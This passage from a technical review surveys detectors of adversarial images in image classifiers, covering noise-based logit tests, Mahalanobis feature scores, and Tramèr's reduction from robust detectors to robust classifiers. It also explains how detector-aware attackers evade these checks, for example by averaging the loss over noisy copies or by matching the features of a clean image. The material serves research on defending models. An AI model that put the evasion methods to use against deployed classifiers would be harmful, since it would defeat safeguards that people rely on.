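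Attacks push the features along the same direction. An attacker who could set the features directly would do best to move them straight along w_z − w_y, where y is the true class and z the target, because sideways movement wastes part of the perturbation budget. Real attackers can only change pixels, but the gradient that PGD follows is approximately this weight difference backpropagated to the pixels, so each step pushes the features in roughly that direction. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size, and that much more of the movement was along the weight difference.

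Adding noise to an adversarial image gives the same result as adding the attacker's change to a noisy copy of the original, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The attacker computed that change for the clean original, so it works less well on the noisy copy.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so random noise as long as the attacker's change typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the attacker's direction. The noise therefore cancels or reinforces about 2% of the change, which is too little to erase it. The rest of the noise's effect must come from how the network responds to the noise and the change together.

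That response cannot be linear. The noise averages to zero, so if the log-odds depended linearly on the pixels around the input, the average gain would be zero for clean and adversarial inputs alike. The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues can account for the attack, but it doesn't predict any average change that a noise test could measure.

Roth and colleagues call the non-linear structure an "adversarial cone". They visualized it by averaging the network's probability for the true class over many two-dimensional slices of image space. One axis of each slice ran from the original image through the adversarial one, and the other ran in a random perpendicular direction. The probability drops sharply along the first axis at the adversarial image, but rises again with a move from that image in the random direction. The network therefore predicts the wrong class within a narrow cone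 and the true class in the region around it.

It makes sense that the surrounding class is the true one, since the adversarial image is very close to its original. For PGD with a limit of 8/255, the distance from the adversarial image to the original averaged 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the training or test set.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A simpler explanation would be that adversarial images lie just across a decision boundary, so any disturbance can push them back. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) explains their sensitivity this way. Roth and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring each image's L2 distance to the nearest boundary, using DeepFool refined with a binary search. Clean images were slightly closer on average, at 0.27 compared with 0.37 for adversarial images.

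An image can be close to a decision boundary and still be stable under random noise, because the shortest path to the boundary runs in one particular direction and noise barely moves the image in any given direction. A clean image has a few directions in which a small step would change its class, but noise almost never moves it far enough along them. For an adversarial image, nearly every direction leads back towards the true class, even if the nearest boundary is a little further away than it is for a clean image.

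Roth's measurement settles whether closeness to the decision boundary contributes to the instability, but only for PGD, whose adversarial inputs tend to lie deep inside the wrong class. Closeness may well contribute for low-margin Carlini-Wagner inputs.

### Results against unaware attackers

Roth and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a limit of 8/255, and five on ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255. They chose the smallest limits at which almost every attack succeeded, because larger changes are easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of the attacks on a wide ResNet and flagged 0.2% of clean images. On a plain four-layer network that was only 73.5% accurate on clean images, it detected 93.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of clean images.

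The ImageNet results were better still, with detection rates of 99.6% to 99.9% and false-alarm rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. This was even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, and each class adds another chance of a false alarm.

Roth's test detected PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a nearly constant rate from 10 to 1,000 steps. Feinman's variability signal had failed on long-running BIM attacks, but Roth's test checks for a shift in the logits towards one class, which can be present even when the prediction hardly varies.

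Roth and colleagues weakened attacks by keeping each pixel change with a set probability and dropping the rest. Weaker attacks were harder to detect but also succeeded less often, so accuracy after correction stayed roughly level across the range of attack strengths.

On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the test did slightly worse against two attacks not used for calibration. It caught 96.1% of inputs from a version of PGD that limits L2 distance, with 1.0% false alarms, and 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner inputs, with 4.8% false alarms. The correction's performance dropped more, with the network classifying 77.9% of the Carlini-Wagner inputs correctly after correction. Accuracy on clean images also fell to 89.7%, from 93.8% without any defence.

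Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that compares the network's output before and after simplifying the image, does better on Carlini-Wagner inputs than on PGD inputs, unlike Roth and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-10, it reportedly caught all Carlini-Wagner inputs but only 55% of PGD inputs, at false-alarm rates below 5%. These results come from a different network, so the comparison is rough. Roth and colleagues suggest that calibrating their test on L2 attacks would improve its Carlini-Wagner detection rate.

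### Roth's own test with a detector-aware attacker

An attacker who knows about the test can't predict the noise but can look for a change to the image that works on average over it. Roth and colleagues simulated this attack by computing each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise from the same source as the detector's. They also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but averaging worked better.

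The table shows results, in percentages, for the three CIFAR-10 networks under PGD. The last column gives the accuracy under PGD of a robustly trained version of each network, without a detector.

| Network | Detected / false alarms, unaware attacker | Detected / false alarms, aware attacker | Accuracy after correction, unaware attacker | Accuracy after correction, aware attacker | Accuracy with robust training |
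|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1 / 0.2 | 71.4 / 4.5 | 92.7 | 56.0 | 55.2 |
| Seven-layer network | 95.0 / 0.8 | 75.5 / 2.8 | 89.5 | 56.6 | 44.4 |
| Four-layer network | 93.8 / 1.4 | 81.3 / 4.1 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 40.4 |

The wide ResNet went from the best-protected network to the worst-protected when the attacker knew about the defense. The drop in protection is larger than the table shows, because Roth and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 5% for the aware attacker instead of 1%, and a looser threshold catches more attacks.

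Still, a 71.4% detection rate was far better than most detectors achieved at the time. Carlini and Wagner had evaded Feinman's variability signal on CIFAR-10 in 98% of attempts.

The fair comparison between the detector with correction and robust training uses the aware attacker, because robust training has no hidden component and PGD already attacks it with full knowledge. Against this attacker, the two are almost level on the wide ResNet, though the detector does better on clean images (91.7% accuracy against 87.3%) and on the two smaller networks. Against the unaware attacker, the detector's lead on the wide ResNet is much larger, at 92.7% to 55.2%.

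These results are reliable only if the attack was strong. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for the same robustly trained ResNet under their 20-step PGD, so Roth's version may have been weaker. Averaging the loss also targets the detector only indirectly, because it makes the wrong label persist under noise without matching the shifts that the detector expects from clean images. Tramèr and colleagues, who later evaluated the test, attribute its success to peculiarities of standard attacks.

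### Counting the steps to another label

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) observed that an attacker who wants an input to withstand random noise has to move it deep into the wrong class, where clean images are rarely found. Random noise seldom changes a clean image's label, but a gradient-based attack can change it in very few steps. Their detector checks for both properties, which are hard to combine.

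The first check adds Gaussian noise to the image and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The second attacks the image with PGD twice, once towards a randomly chosen class and once towards any other class, and counts the steps until the label changes. The detector rejects the image if the noise changes the probabilities too much or if either count is too high.

Yu and colleagues tracked stability under noise and the number of steps needed to reach another class while an attacker optimised 1,000 ImageNet images against the noise check alone. After about 100 attack steps, the adversarial images were as stable under noise as clean ones. At about the same point, their step counts to another class began to rise, and after 400 attack steps the middle ranges of the counts for clean and adversarial images hardly overlapped. Images from an unaware attacker were unstable under noise,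 but their step counts were similar to those of clean images. The similar step counts agree with Roth's finding that distance to the boundary doesn't separate adversarial from clean images.

The combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD inputs and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate when the attacker was unaware of the detector and had an L∞ limit of 0.03, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues then built an attack against all the checks at once and raised the limit to 0.1, which often leaves visible marks. In the attacker's best setting, the detector caught 49.0% of inputs at a 20% false-alarm rate and 26.4% at 10%. The noise check alone caught fewer than 7% in its worst case, at a 20% false-alarm rate. That is worse than flagging images at random, so the attack had made adversarial images look more stable than clean ones.

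The second check clearly makes detection harder for an attacker to evade. But a detector that rejects one in five clean images and misses half of the attacks has little practical use, and Yu and colleagues call the false-alarm rate relatively high.

The approach also needs a network that is stable under noise. Yu and colleagues' ImageNet network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only 0.01. Small images also tend to lie further from decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate was 37.4% at a 20% false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector where the two assumptions fail.

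### Training a classifier on the responses to noise

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, leave it to a trained classifier to decide which responses to noise are suspicious. For an input with predicted class c, they add noise and compute the relative drop in the network's score for c:

r = ( F_c(x) − F_c(x + η) ) / F_c(x)

They repeat this for 50 noise draws and summarise the 50 drops by 17 quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of five percentage points. They then train a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate clean from adversarial inputs using these 17 numbers. The detector uses only the network's output scores, so it can be attached to a model whose weights the defender can't see. But training it requires examples of attacks, which the basic version of Roth's test uses only to set thresholds.

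A short calculation shows how much noise the method needs. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the adversarial input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the component of the noise towards the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If p is the chance that this component exceeds d, the chance that at least one of m noisy copies crosses the boundary is

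1 − (1 − p)^m

With 50 copies, this chance reaches about 63% only if p is at least 1/50, which requires d to be at most about 2.05σ, or about 0.1 when σ = 0.05. At twice that distance, the chance falls to roughly 0.2%. When Huang and colleagues made the attacker's changes larger, detection remained effective up to a size of about 0.1 and then declined steadily.

The calculation is pessimistic because it places the original image on the boundary and counts only noise that changes the label. The detector also reacts to smaller drops in the score. In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98.7% of Carlini-Wagner inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, although the changes averaged 0.29 in size.

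Huang and colleagues obtained that figure after retraining the protected network on noisy images, which makes noise change its output less on clean images and so makes them easier to tell from attacks. Without retraining, detection of Carlini-Wagner inputs fell to 77.1%. Retraining lowered accuracy on clean images by one to three percentage points, and it means the method no longer has the advantage of leaving the network unchanged.

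The detector generalised fairly well. When trained on BIM inputs instead of Carlini-Wagner inputs, it still detected 95% of the Carlini-Wagner inputs. Huang and colleagues also made adversarial images with two other networks and used them against the protected one. The detector caught at least 96% of these, except for images made with JSMA, an attack that concentrates its changes on a few pixels. The detection rates for JSMA images from the two networks were 79% and 52%.

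The tests with a detector-aware attacker are less convincing. Raising the average confidence of the Carlini-Wagner inputs from 73% to 97% reduced the detection rate of the detector trained on BIM from 95% to 83.7%. Averaging the attack's gradients over noise reduced detection of DeepFool inputs from 99.8% to 94.4%, but increased detection of BIM inputs from 91.2% to 96.7%. An attack designed to evade the detector should not be easier to detect than one that isn't, so the BIM result suggests that the attack was badly optimised.

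The last test added the detector's score to the attacker's objective, and the detector still caught 95.6% of adversarial inputs. But Huang and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and estimated the gradient by changing one pixel slightly at a time. They found that the detector's randomness swamped these estimates. An attacker could average out that randomness by running the detector more times.

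### The amount of noise and the cost

Every version of the test depends on adding the right amount of noise. Too little leaves the attack intact, and too much disturbs clean images as well. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured how far noise moved the image features of CLIP, a model that labels pictures by matching them to written descriptions. Adversarial images moved slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. Malik et al. suggest that weak noise leaves an adversarial image trapped in its small region of feature space, while strong noise knocks it out. A defender who expects adversarial inputs to be unstable would therefore flag the wrong images if the noise were too weak. In robustly trained versions of CLIP, the difference between adversarial and clean images largely disappeared.

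The best amount of noise also varies between attacks. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*, applied a simple version of the test to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Their networks only classify images as healthy or diseased, so the test tracks a single output. The detector flags an image if noise shifts this output by more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean images. The best noise level was 0.01 for DeepFool and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the other attacks, depending on the network and the type of image. With the noise level fixed at 0.03, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks on average, with 3.0% false alarms.

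That average comes from favourable conditions. The attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image just past the boundary, where noise can most easily push it back. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also left out images that the network misclassified before the attack. They say it is impossible to craft an attack that adapts to the test, but they did not try one. The averaging attacks of Roth's and Yu's groups are direct evidence against the claim.

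Noise tests need many more runs of the network than a Mahalanobis score, which takes one run, or two runs and a gradient with input pre-processing. Roth and colleagues drew 256 noisy copies of each image for every combination of noise type (uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli) and strength, then took a majority vote over the combinations. Three types at three strengths each would mean 2,304 runs per image. Using only the best combination and fewer copies made the test about ten times faster without a large loss of performance. The defender must also compute the means and standard deviations on clean images once for each network. With 256 copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this takes 12.8 million runs per combination.

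Huang and colleagues need 50 noisy copies per image, and Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska take the median of eight. A graphics processor can run the copies side by side, so the delay grows less than the computation. The steps in Yu's counts can't run side by side, because each step of an attack depends on the previous one. Yu's detector allows up to 200 steps for the count towards a chosen class and up to 1,000 for the other. It took about five seconds on a clean ImageNet picture, and the noise check took less than a tenth of a second of that.

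## The view that neither signal belongs to adversarial inputs as such

An input is adversarial if it is close to a natural input and the network gets it wrong. This definition doesn't require distant features or unstable logits. Sceptics argue that detectors learn traits of the attacks researchers tested, and that a different attack could cause the same errors without those traits. Carlini and Wagner took this view in 2017 after attacking ten detectors.

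Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, explain why this should be expected. They distinguish properties that a network needs to classify ordinary images correctly from "subtle" ones, without which it could classify just as well. They consider the instability of adversarial logits subtle. Good accuracy on clean images does not determine how the logits of an altered image respond to noise.

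The attacker therefore has a lot of freedom. As long as the wrong class has the highest logit, the label stays the same wherever the features end up and however the logits react to noise.

The conjecture of Roth and colleagues is compatible with this, because it covers only "common" attacks and not every possible one.

### Two ways to fail the noise test

Tramèr and colleagues made the sceptics' argument concrete for the logit-perturbation test by splitting its statistic into two terms. Leaving out the standardisation, the test measures how much a rival class z gains on the predicted class y when the defender adds noise. The average gain is the sum of

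s₁ = average over η of [ f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η) ]

s₂ = f_y(x) − f_z(x)

The term s₁ measures sensitivity to noise as the rival's lead over the predicted class on noisy copies of the input. It is negative while the predicted class stays ahead and positive if noise usually puts the rival ahead. The term s₂ measures confidence as the predicted class's lead on the input before the defender adds any noise.

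In the earlier example of a cat photograph that the network labels "dog", the dog and cat logits were 10 and 6 without noise and averaged 8 and 7.5 with noise. So s₁ is 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 and s₂ is 10 − 6 = 4, and their sum is the gain of 3.5.

A gain of 3.5 can arise in different ways. The table compares that photograph with three invented ones, all labelled "dog". The score again uses the clean-image mean gain of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.75.

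| Photograph | Dog's lead without noise (s₂) | Cat's lead with noise (s₁) | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 4 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Altered cat from the earlier example | 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Altered cat, very confident error | 28 | −24.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Altered cat, barely misclassified | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The very confident error resembles a PGD input. Because PGD keeps raising the loss, its inputs tend to have a much larger s₂ than clean images. In the table, noise removes an eighth of the lead of the class "dog" from both the clean photograph and the confident error, so the error is proportionally no less stable. The test flags it because its lead falls by 3.5, from 28, while the clean photograph's falls by only 0.5, from 4. Real PGD inputs may well be less stable than that, but their excess confidence could be enough for the test to detect them.

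The barely misclassified photograph resembles a low-margin Carlini-Wagner input, which lies just past the decision boundary. Its s₂ is small, but its s₁ is large because noise easily pushes it back across the boundary.

The split also helps explain why Roth's detector-aware attack left most inputs detectable. Averaging the loss over noisy copies makes the wrong label persist under noise, which lowers s₁, but it doesn't stop PGD from driving s₂ far above its usual level. Excess confidence is also consistent with the slightly greater distance from the decision boundary that Roth and colleagues measured for PGD inputs.

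An altered cat whose logits lead by 4 without noise and by 3.5 with it would have the same numbers as the clean dog in the table, and would pass. To be ordinary on both terms, an input must be about as stable under noise as a typical clean image and no more confident. Clean images of dogs meet both conditions, so the label "dog" doesn't prevent an input from meeting them. Experiments are still needed to determine whether an attacker can find such an input close to a given picture of a cat.

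Tramèr and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, an attacker who matches the confidence of clean inputs also matches their stability under random noise, because an input's distance to the decision boundary determines both. In a deep network, an input can match one without the other, so the attacker has to attend to both.

The same reasoning applies to Yu and colleagues' detector, which assumes that no adversarial input is both stable under noise and only a few attack steps from another class. Clean images have both properties, so the assumption is about how hard it is to find such inputs near a particular image.

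### Features that match a clean image's

A similar argument applies to distance scores. Suppose that a detector computes its score from the features φ(x) at the last layer and uses nothing else. If an altered cat x′ has the same features as some clean photograph of a dog, g, then

φ(x′) = φ(g) implies score(x′) = score(g)

The logits are also equal, because the network computes them from the same features. The network labels x′ "dog", and the detector can flag it only by flagging the clean dog image too. This holds for the Mahalanobis score, kernel density and any other statistic computed from those features, however much training data the defender has.

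An altered image can get an ordinary Mahalanobis score without exactly matching a clean image's features. In a network with 512 features, a typical clean image lies about 22.6 units (the square root of 512) from its class mean in Mahalanobis distance. By the triangle inequality, an altered image one unit away from that clean image lies at most 23.6 units from the mean. Its squared distance is then at most about 558, compared with 512 for the clean image. Under the Gaussian model, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 32, so many clean images lie farther from the mean than the altered one.

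The mismatch has to be small in Mahalanobis distance, though, and an attacker who minimises only straight-line distance may not achieve this. In the earlier two-feature example, the second feature had a standard deviation of 0.2, so an error of 0.5 in that feature counts as 2.5 units. An attacker who knows the covariance matrix can minimise the Mahalanobis distance instead.

This argument matters only if an altered image can have the features of an image from another class. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that it can, at least approximately. They took a source image and a "guide" image of another class, and searched for the image whose features at a chosen layer came closest to the guide's, without changing any colour value of the source by more than 10 steps out of 255. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, CaffeNet, an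 early image network, gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never the source's, although the search didn't use labels.

Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the altered images' features looked unnatural. In six networks, between 71% and 91% of altered images had the same three nearest neighbours in the training data as their guide. The researchers then fitted a local Gaussian model around each guide, compared the altered image's likelihood with that of the guide's other neighbours, and found that the altered images were "not outliers per se". These networks are old, and a local model around one guide is not the class-wide score that Lee and colleagues use, but both methods test whether an image's features are unusual under a Gaussian model.

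The argument is weaker for detectors that use several layers. An attacker can't match the guide at every layer, because the altered image's pixels have to stay close to the source. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the features at different depths, those from lower layers resembled the source and those from higher layers resembled the guide. The features have to change from one to the other somewhere in between, and a detector might pick up that change.

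Lee's multi-layer score isn't designed to detect that change, because the nearest class can differ from layer to layer. An image that looks like an ordinary cat in the early layers and an ordinary dog in the late ones could score well in both. Only the middle layers, where the features may be a mixture that resembles neither class, would worsen its score. A detector that checked whether the layers agreed on the class would be harder to evade.

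Matching the features of one clean image isn't enough to pass the noise test, because that test runs the network on noisy copies of the input. The attacker also has to make the logits of those copies look ordinary, which is the s₁ condition.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Adversarial inputs do share one property, which is that the network mislabels them. A detector that relied on this property would have to determine the right label, or at least that the network's label was wrong. Tramèr's reduction, the proof mentioned earlier that turns a robust detector into a robust classifier, makes this precise.

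Take a detector f that either gives an input a label or rejects it. Call it robust at distance ε on a clean image x with true label y if two conditions hold:

- f gives x the label y.
- f either gives the label y to every input within distance ε of x or rejects it.

The first condition excludes detectors that reject everything. From f, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x̂, which someone may have altered, it works as follows:

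1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a label, output that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

This classifier is correct on every x̂ within ε/2 of x. If f accepts x̂, its label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input, since f accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find some other input x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. Since f accepts x′, f must label x′ as y.

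The new classifier's failure rate at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's at ε. Accuracy on clean images doesn't suffer, because the classifier copies the detector whenever the detector accepts.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three to turn 000 into 111, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages. In the proof, clean images correspond to valid messages, and searching for a nearby accepted input corresponds to choosing the nearest valid message.

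The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a slow detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input if the classifier assigns a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. This detector rejects more clean images, and its accuracy on them may be as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### What the reduction implies about published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem as a plausibility check. For each of 14 published detectors, he computed a lower limit on the share of images it handled correctly by subtracting its false alarms, its missed attacks and the network's ordinary errors from 100%. By the theorem, if the detector was robust, there would be a classifier, though a slow one, that was at least that accurate at half the distance. He compared that accuracy with the most accurate robust classifiers of the time, and 12 of the 14 detectors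 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows six of the detectors already discussed.

| Detector | Data | Distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Handwritten digits | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | Handwritten digits | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
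| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The figure for Lee's detector is more informative than the one for the other main method. If the detector caught every change of up to 20/255 as reliably as it caught the attacks in Lee's tests, it would yield a classifier 22 percentage points more accurate than the best one known. But Lee tested only attackers who did not know about the detector, and Tramèr treated such results as approximations of the worst case. The comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that the detection rates would hold against all attacks, but not to doubt the rates measured in those tests.

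Roth et al.'s detector passes the check, and 66% is roughly what their own detector-aware attack would imply. Passing only means that the claim is not too good to be true. Even a detector with modest claimed performance can fail against a better attack.

Certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a given limit can defeat them, test the factor of two more cleanly. One certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 4/255, so by the theorem there should be a detector that handles 39% at 8/255. The best certified detector at that distance reached 37% and was fast enough to use.

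### What the reduction does not show

Searching every input within ε/2 of an image is infeasible in practice, because there are far too many of them and neural networks have no simple structure that would shorten the search. The theorem matters only if slow classifiers can't easily be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks they can't, at least with current methods, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Robust training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the classifiers make their errors on new ones. He presents this as evidence and leaves the question open.

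In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task and prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input is robust on it, while an attacker can defeat any model the defender fixes in advance. They designed the task for the proof, and it is generative, meaning that a question can have many valid answers. The proof doesn't show whether extra computation would help to label photographs. They also cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the tested defences that compute more at test time did better than fixed ones against tailored attacks.

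The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, so it covers only changes measured in a way that satisfies the inequality. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, a sticker-like area of altered pixels, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. That measure violates the inequality, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem's most important condition for the two detectors is that a detector must withstand every change up to ε. A detector that catches 99% of PGD inputs but misses a few inputs that PGD never finds doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't show whether a better classifier exists. The reduction also places no limit on how well a detector can do against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

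### The defenders' reply

Defenders can accept most of this and still use their detectors. Roth and colleagues say that their method works whatever the origin of adversarial inputs, as long as the inputs leave regularities in the network's features, for instance under noise. On this view, a regularity that every common attack produces is useful to a defender who mostly faces common attacks, even if an adversarial input could be made without it.

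Having to pass the detector may also make attacks harder. The input must both fool the network and pass the detector, within the same limit on the size of the perturbation. Some previously vulnerable images may have no such input within that limit, and others may require a larger perturbation or more computing time.

How much larger an attacker's changes must be to evade detection depends on the detector, and the early evidence is discouraging. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner evaded detector networks like the digit detector described earlier with changes less than 5% larger. Of the ten detectors they studied, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. A rough count suggests why such a small increase can be enough. To pass the noise test on CIFAR-10, an attacker has to control ten logits without noise and ten average logits with it, and can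 adjust 3,072 pixel values to do so. The count isn't proof, because each value can change only slightly.

Evading detection could be much harder on a robustly trained network. Tramèr and colleagues note that on such networks it is hard to give an altered image the logits of a clean image from another class, so the matching argument is much weaker. They leave open how well the noise test would work on these networks. But the signal itself may be weaker, as it was in the robustly trained versions of CLIP.

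## Do the signals appear across attacks, models and data types?

If the two detectors respond to traits of the attacks their designers used, as the sceptics argue, they should do worse on other attacks, networks and kinds of data, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detectors. Lee and colleagues began to test this by fitting their detector on FGSM alone, and it still worked well on two of the three other attacks. But they used only small pictures, two similar families of network and four attacks, all based on gradients. Researchers have since tried both kinds of detector on a much wider range of attacks, networks and data.

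### The Mahalanobis score against newer attacks

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares the Mahalanobis score with the paper's own detector on 13 attacks against an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows each detector's accuracy, in percent, at telling clean inputs from adversarial ones for ten of the attacks. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

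| Attack | What the attacker does | Mahalanobis | Kaul's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Takes repeated gradient steps within a limit | 91.3 | 97.8 |
| Square Attack | Tries random squares of altered pixels, without gradients | 89.2 | 97.6 |
| Patch | Covers part of the picture with an altered area | 86.4 | 98.0 |
| FGSM | Takes a single gradient step | 73.8 | 98.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 73.6 | 97.0 |
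| AutoAttack | Runs a fixed set of four attacks | 68.9 | 97.9 |
| Auto-PGD | Runs PGD with step sizes that adjust automatically | 68.3 | 97.6 |
| Universal perturbation | Applies one change that works on many pictures | 66.4 | 97.8 |
| Frequency attack | Changes chosen spatial frequencies | 49.9 | 95.1 |
| Gaussian blur | Blurs the picture | 49.8 | 85.7 |

Across all 13 attacks, the Mahalanobis score averaged 69% accuracy and the new detector averaged 96%. The Mahalanobis score beat three other established detectors on seven of the attacks, but on four attacks its accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

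The Mahalanobis score was 23 points less accurate on Auto-PGD than on PGD, although the two attacks have the same goal and use the same kind of steps. This gap supports the sceptics, because the step size shouldn't matter so much if every successful attack pushed features far from the training data.

Some of the shortfall may come from how Kaul and colleagues set up the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.94% on FGSM, which would mean about 99% accuracy if the scores followed two normal distributions with equal variance. Kaul and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy. Differences in the network, attack strength and fitting could all contribute, and much of the performance of Lee's detector came from layer weights fitted on attack examples.

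The results also depend on the network. For six attacks, Kaul and colleagues repeated the comparison on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into tiles and processes them as a sequence. They report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis score had an F1 of 0.65 to 0.67 for every attack. If half the inputs are adversarial, a detector that flags everything gets 0.67, because it misses nothing and half of its flags are correct. The Mahalanobis score therefore probably gave almost no information about which inputs were adversarial on this network. On the ResNet, its F1 ranged from 0.91 for PGD to 0.31 for AdvAD, a 2024 attack designed to make especially faint changes.

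Kaul's detector checks whether an input has matching neighbours in two representations, the network's feature space and a coarsened copy of the picture, rather than measuring how far the input lies from the training data. To make the copy, the defender multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten and rounds the result up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret random bit. With a factor of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it ends up as 0.37 or 0.41.

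An attack moves the picture towards another class in feature space but, according to Kaul and colleagues, changes its neighbours among the coarsened pictures much less. They measure the mismatch with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points in one set with those in another, so the two sets can lie in different spaces. The detector computes it for nearest neighbours and for cluster centres, compares the neighbours' class labels, and passes the six resulting numbers to a support vector machine.

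Because it compares features with pixels, this design avoids the weakness that Sabour's experiments exposed in scores computed from the features alone.

However, the guarantee in the paper's title, a minimum mismatch, holds only if the distances from the adversarial input to its neighbours in feature space contain a gap wider than its whole neighbourhood among the coarsened pictures. Blurring undermines part of the method's reasoning because it distorts both representations in similar ways. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance also takes more computation than simpler scores.

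### Noise responses and disagreement between layers

Detectors based on noise have equally uneven results. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested Yu's detector, which combines a noise check with step counts, on a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested local intrinsic dimensionality and two methods of their own, a recovery test and a logit test. The table gives AUROC in percent. The row for local intrinsic dimensionality shows results when the fitting data included the attack.

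| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 73.61 | 67.98 | 55.68 | 56.33 | 85.94 |
| Yu's detector | 84.51 | 58.59 | 91.02 | 53.55 | 95.82 |
| Recovery test | 99.93 | 96.89 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 85.38 |
| Logit test | 97.50 | 98.61 | 97.08 | 99.60 | 97.47 |
| Recovery and logit tests combined | 99.85 | 99.37 | 99.91 | 99.99 | 95.95 |

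Yu's detector was excellent on Square Attack and close to chance on AutoAttack, with the same network and images. On ImageNet, with a different network, its AUROC on PGD was 86.00%, compared with 58.59% on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' warning that their approach needs a network that is stable under noise. It doesn't explain why the detector did worse on Carlini-Wagner inputs from ImageNet (80.79%) than on those from CIFAR-10 (91.02%).

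Local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUROC of 55.68% on Carlini-Wagner inputs from CIFAR-10, lower than in either Ma's or Lee's experiments, which had already differed from each other. On AutoAttack, it scored 56.33% in Yun's test, but Wang, Li and colleagues measured 91.24% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*.

Yun's recovery test looks for the point in the network where an attack takes effect. Using clean images only, the defender trains a small network R_k for each middle layer k, which reconstructs that layer's features z_k from the last layer's features z_L. For a new input, the reconstruction error is

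e_k = ‖z_k − R_k(z_L)‖²

A score is high only when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. An image with the early features of a cat and the late features of a dog should produce such errors, because the network R_k would reconstruct the early features of a dog. Lee's score can miss this disagreement between layers.

The logit test is similar to the noise test, but the defender learns up to six alterations of the image instead of adding random noise. On clean images, these alterations change the network's intermediate features but barely change its output. An input is suspicious if its output changes a lot relative to how much its features change.

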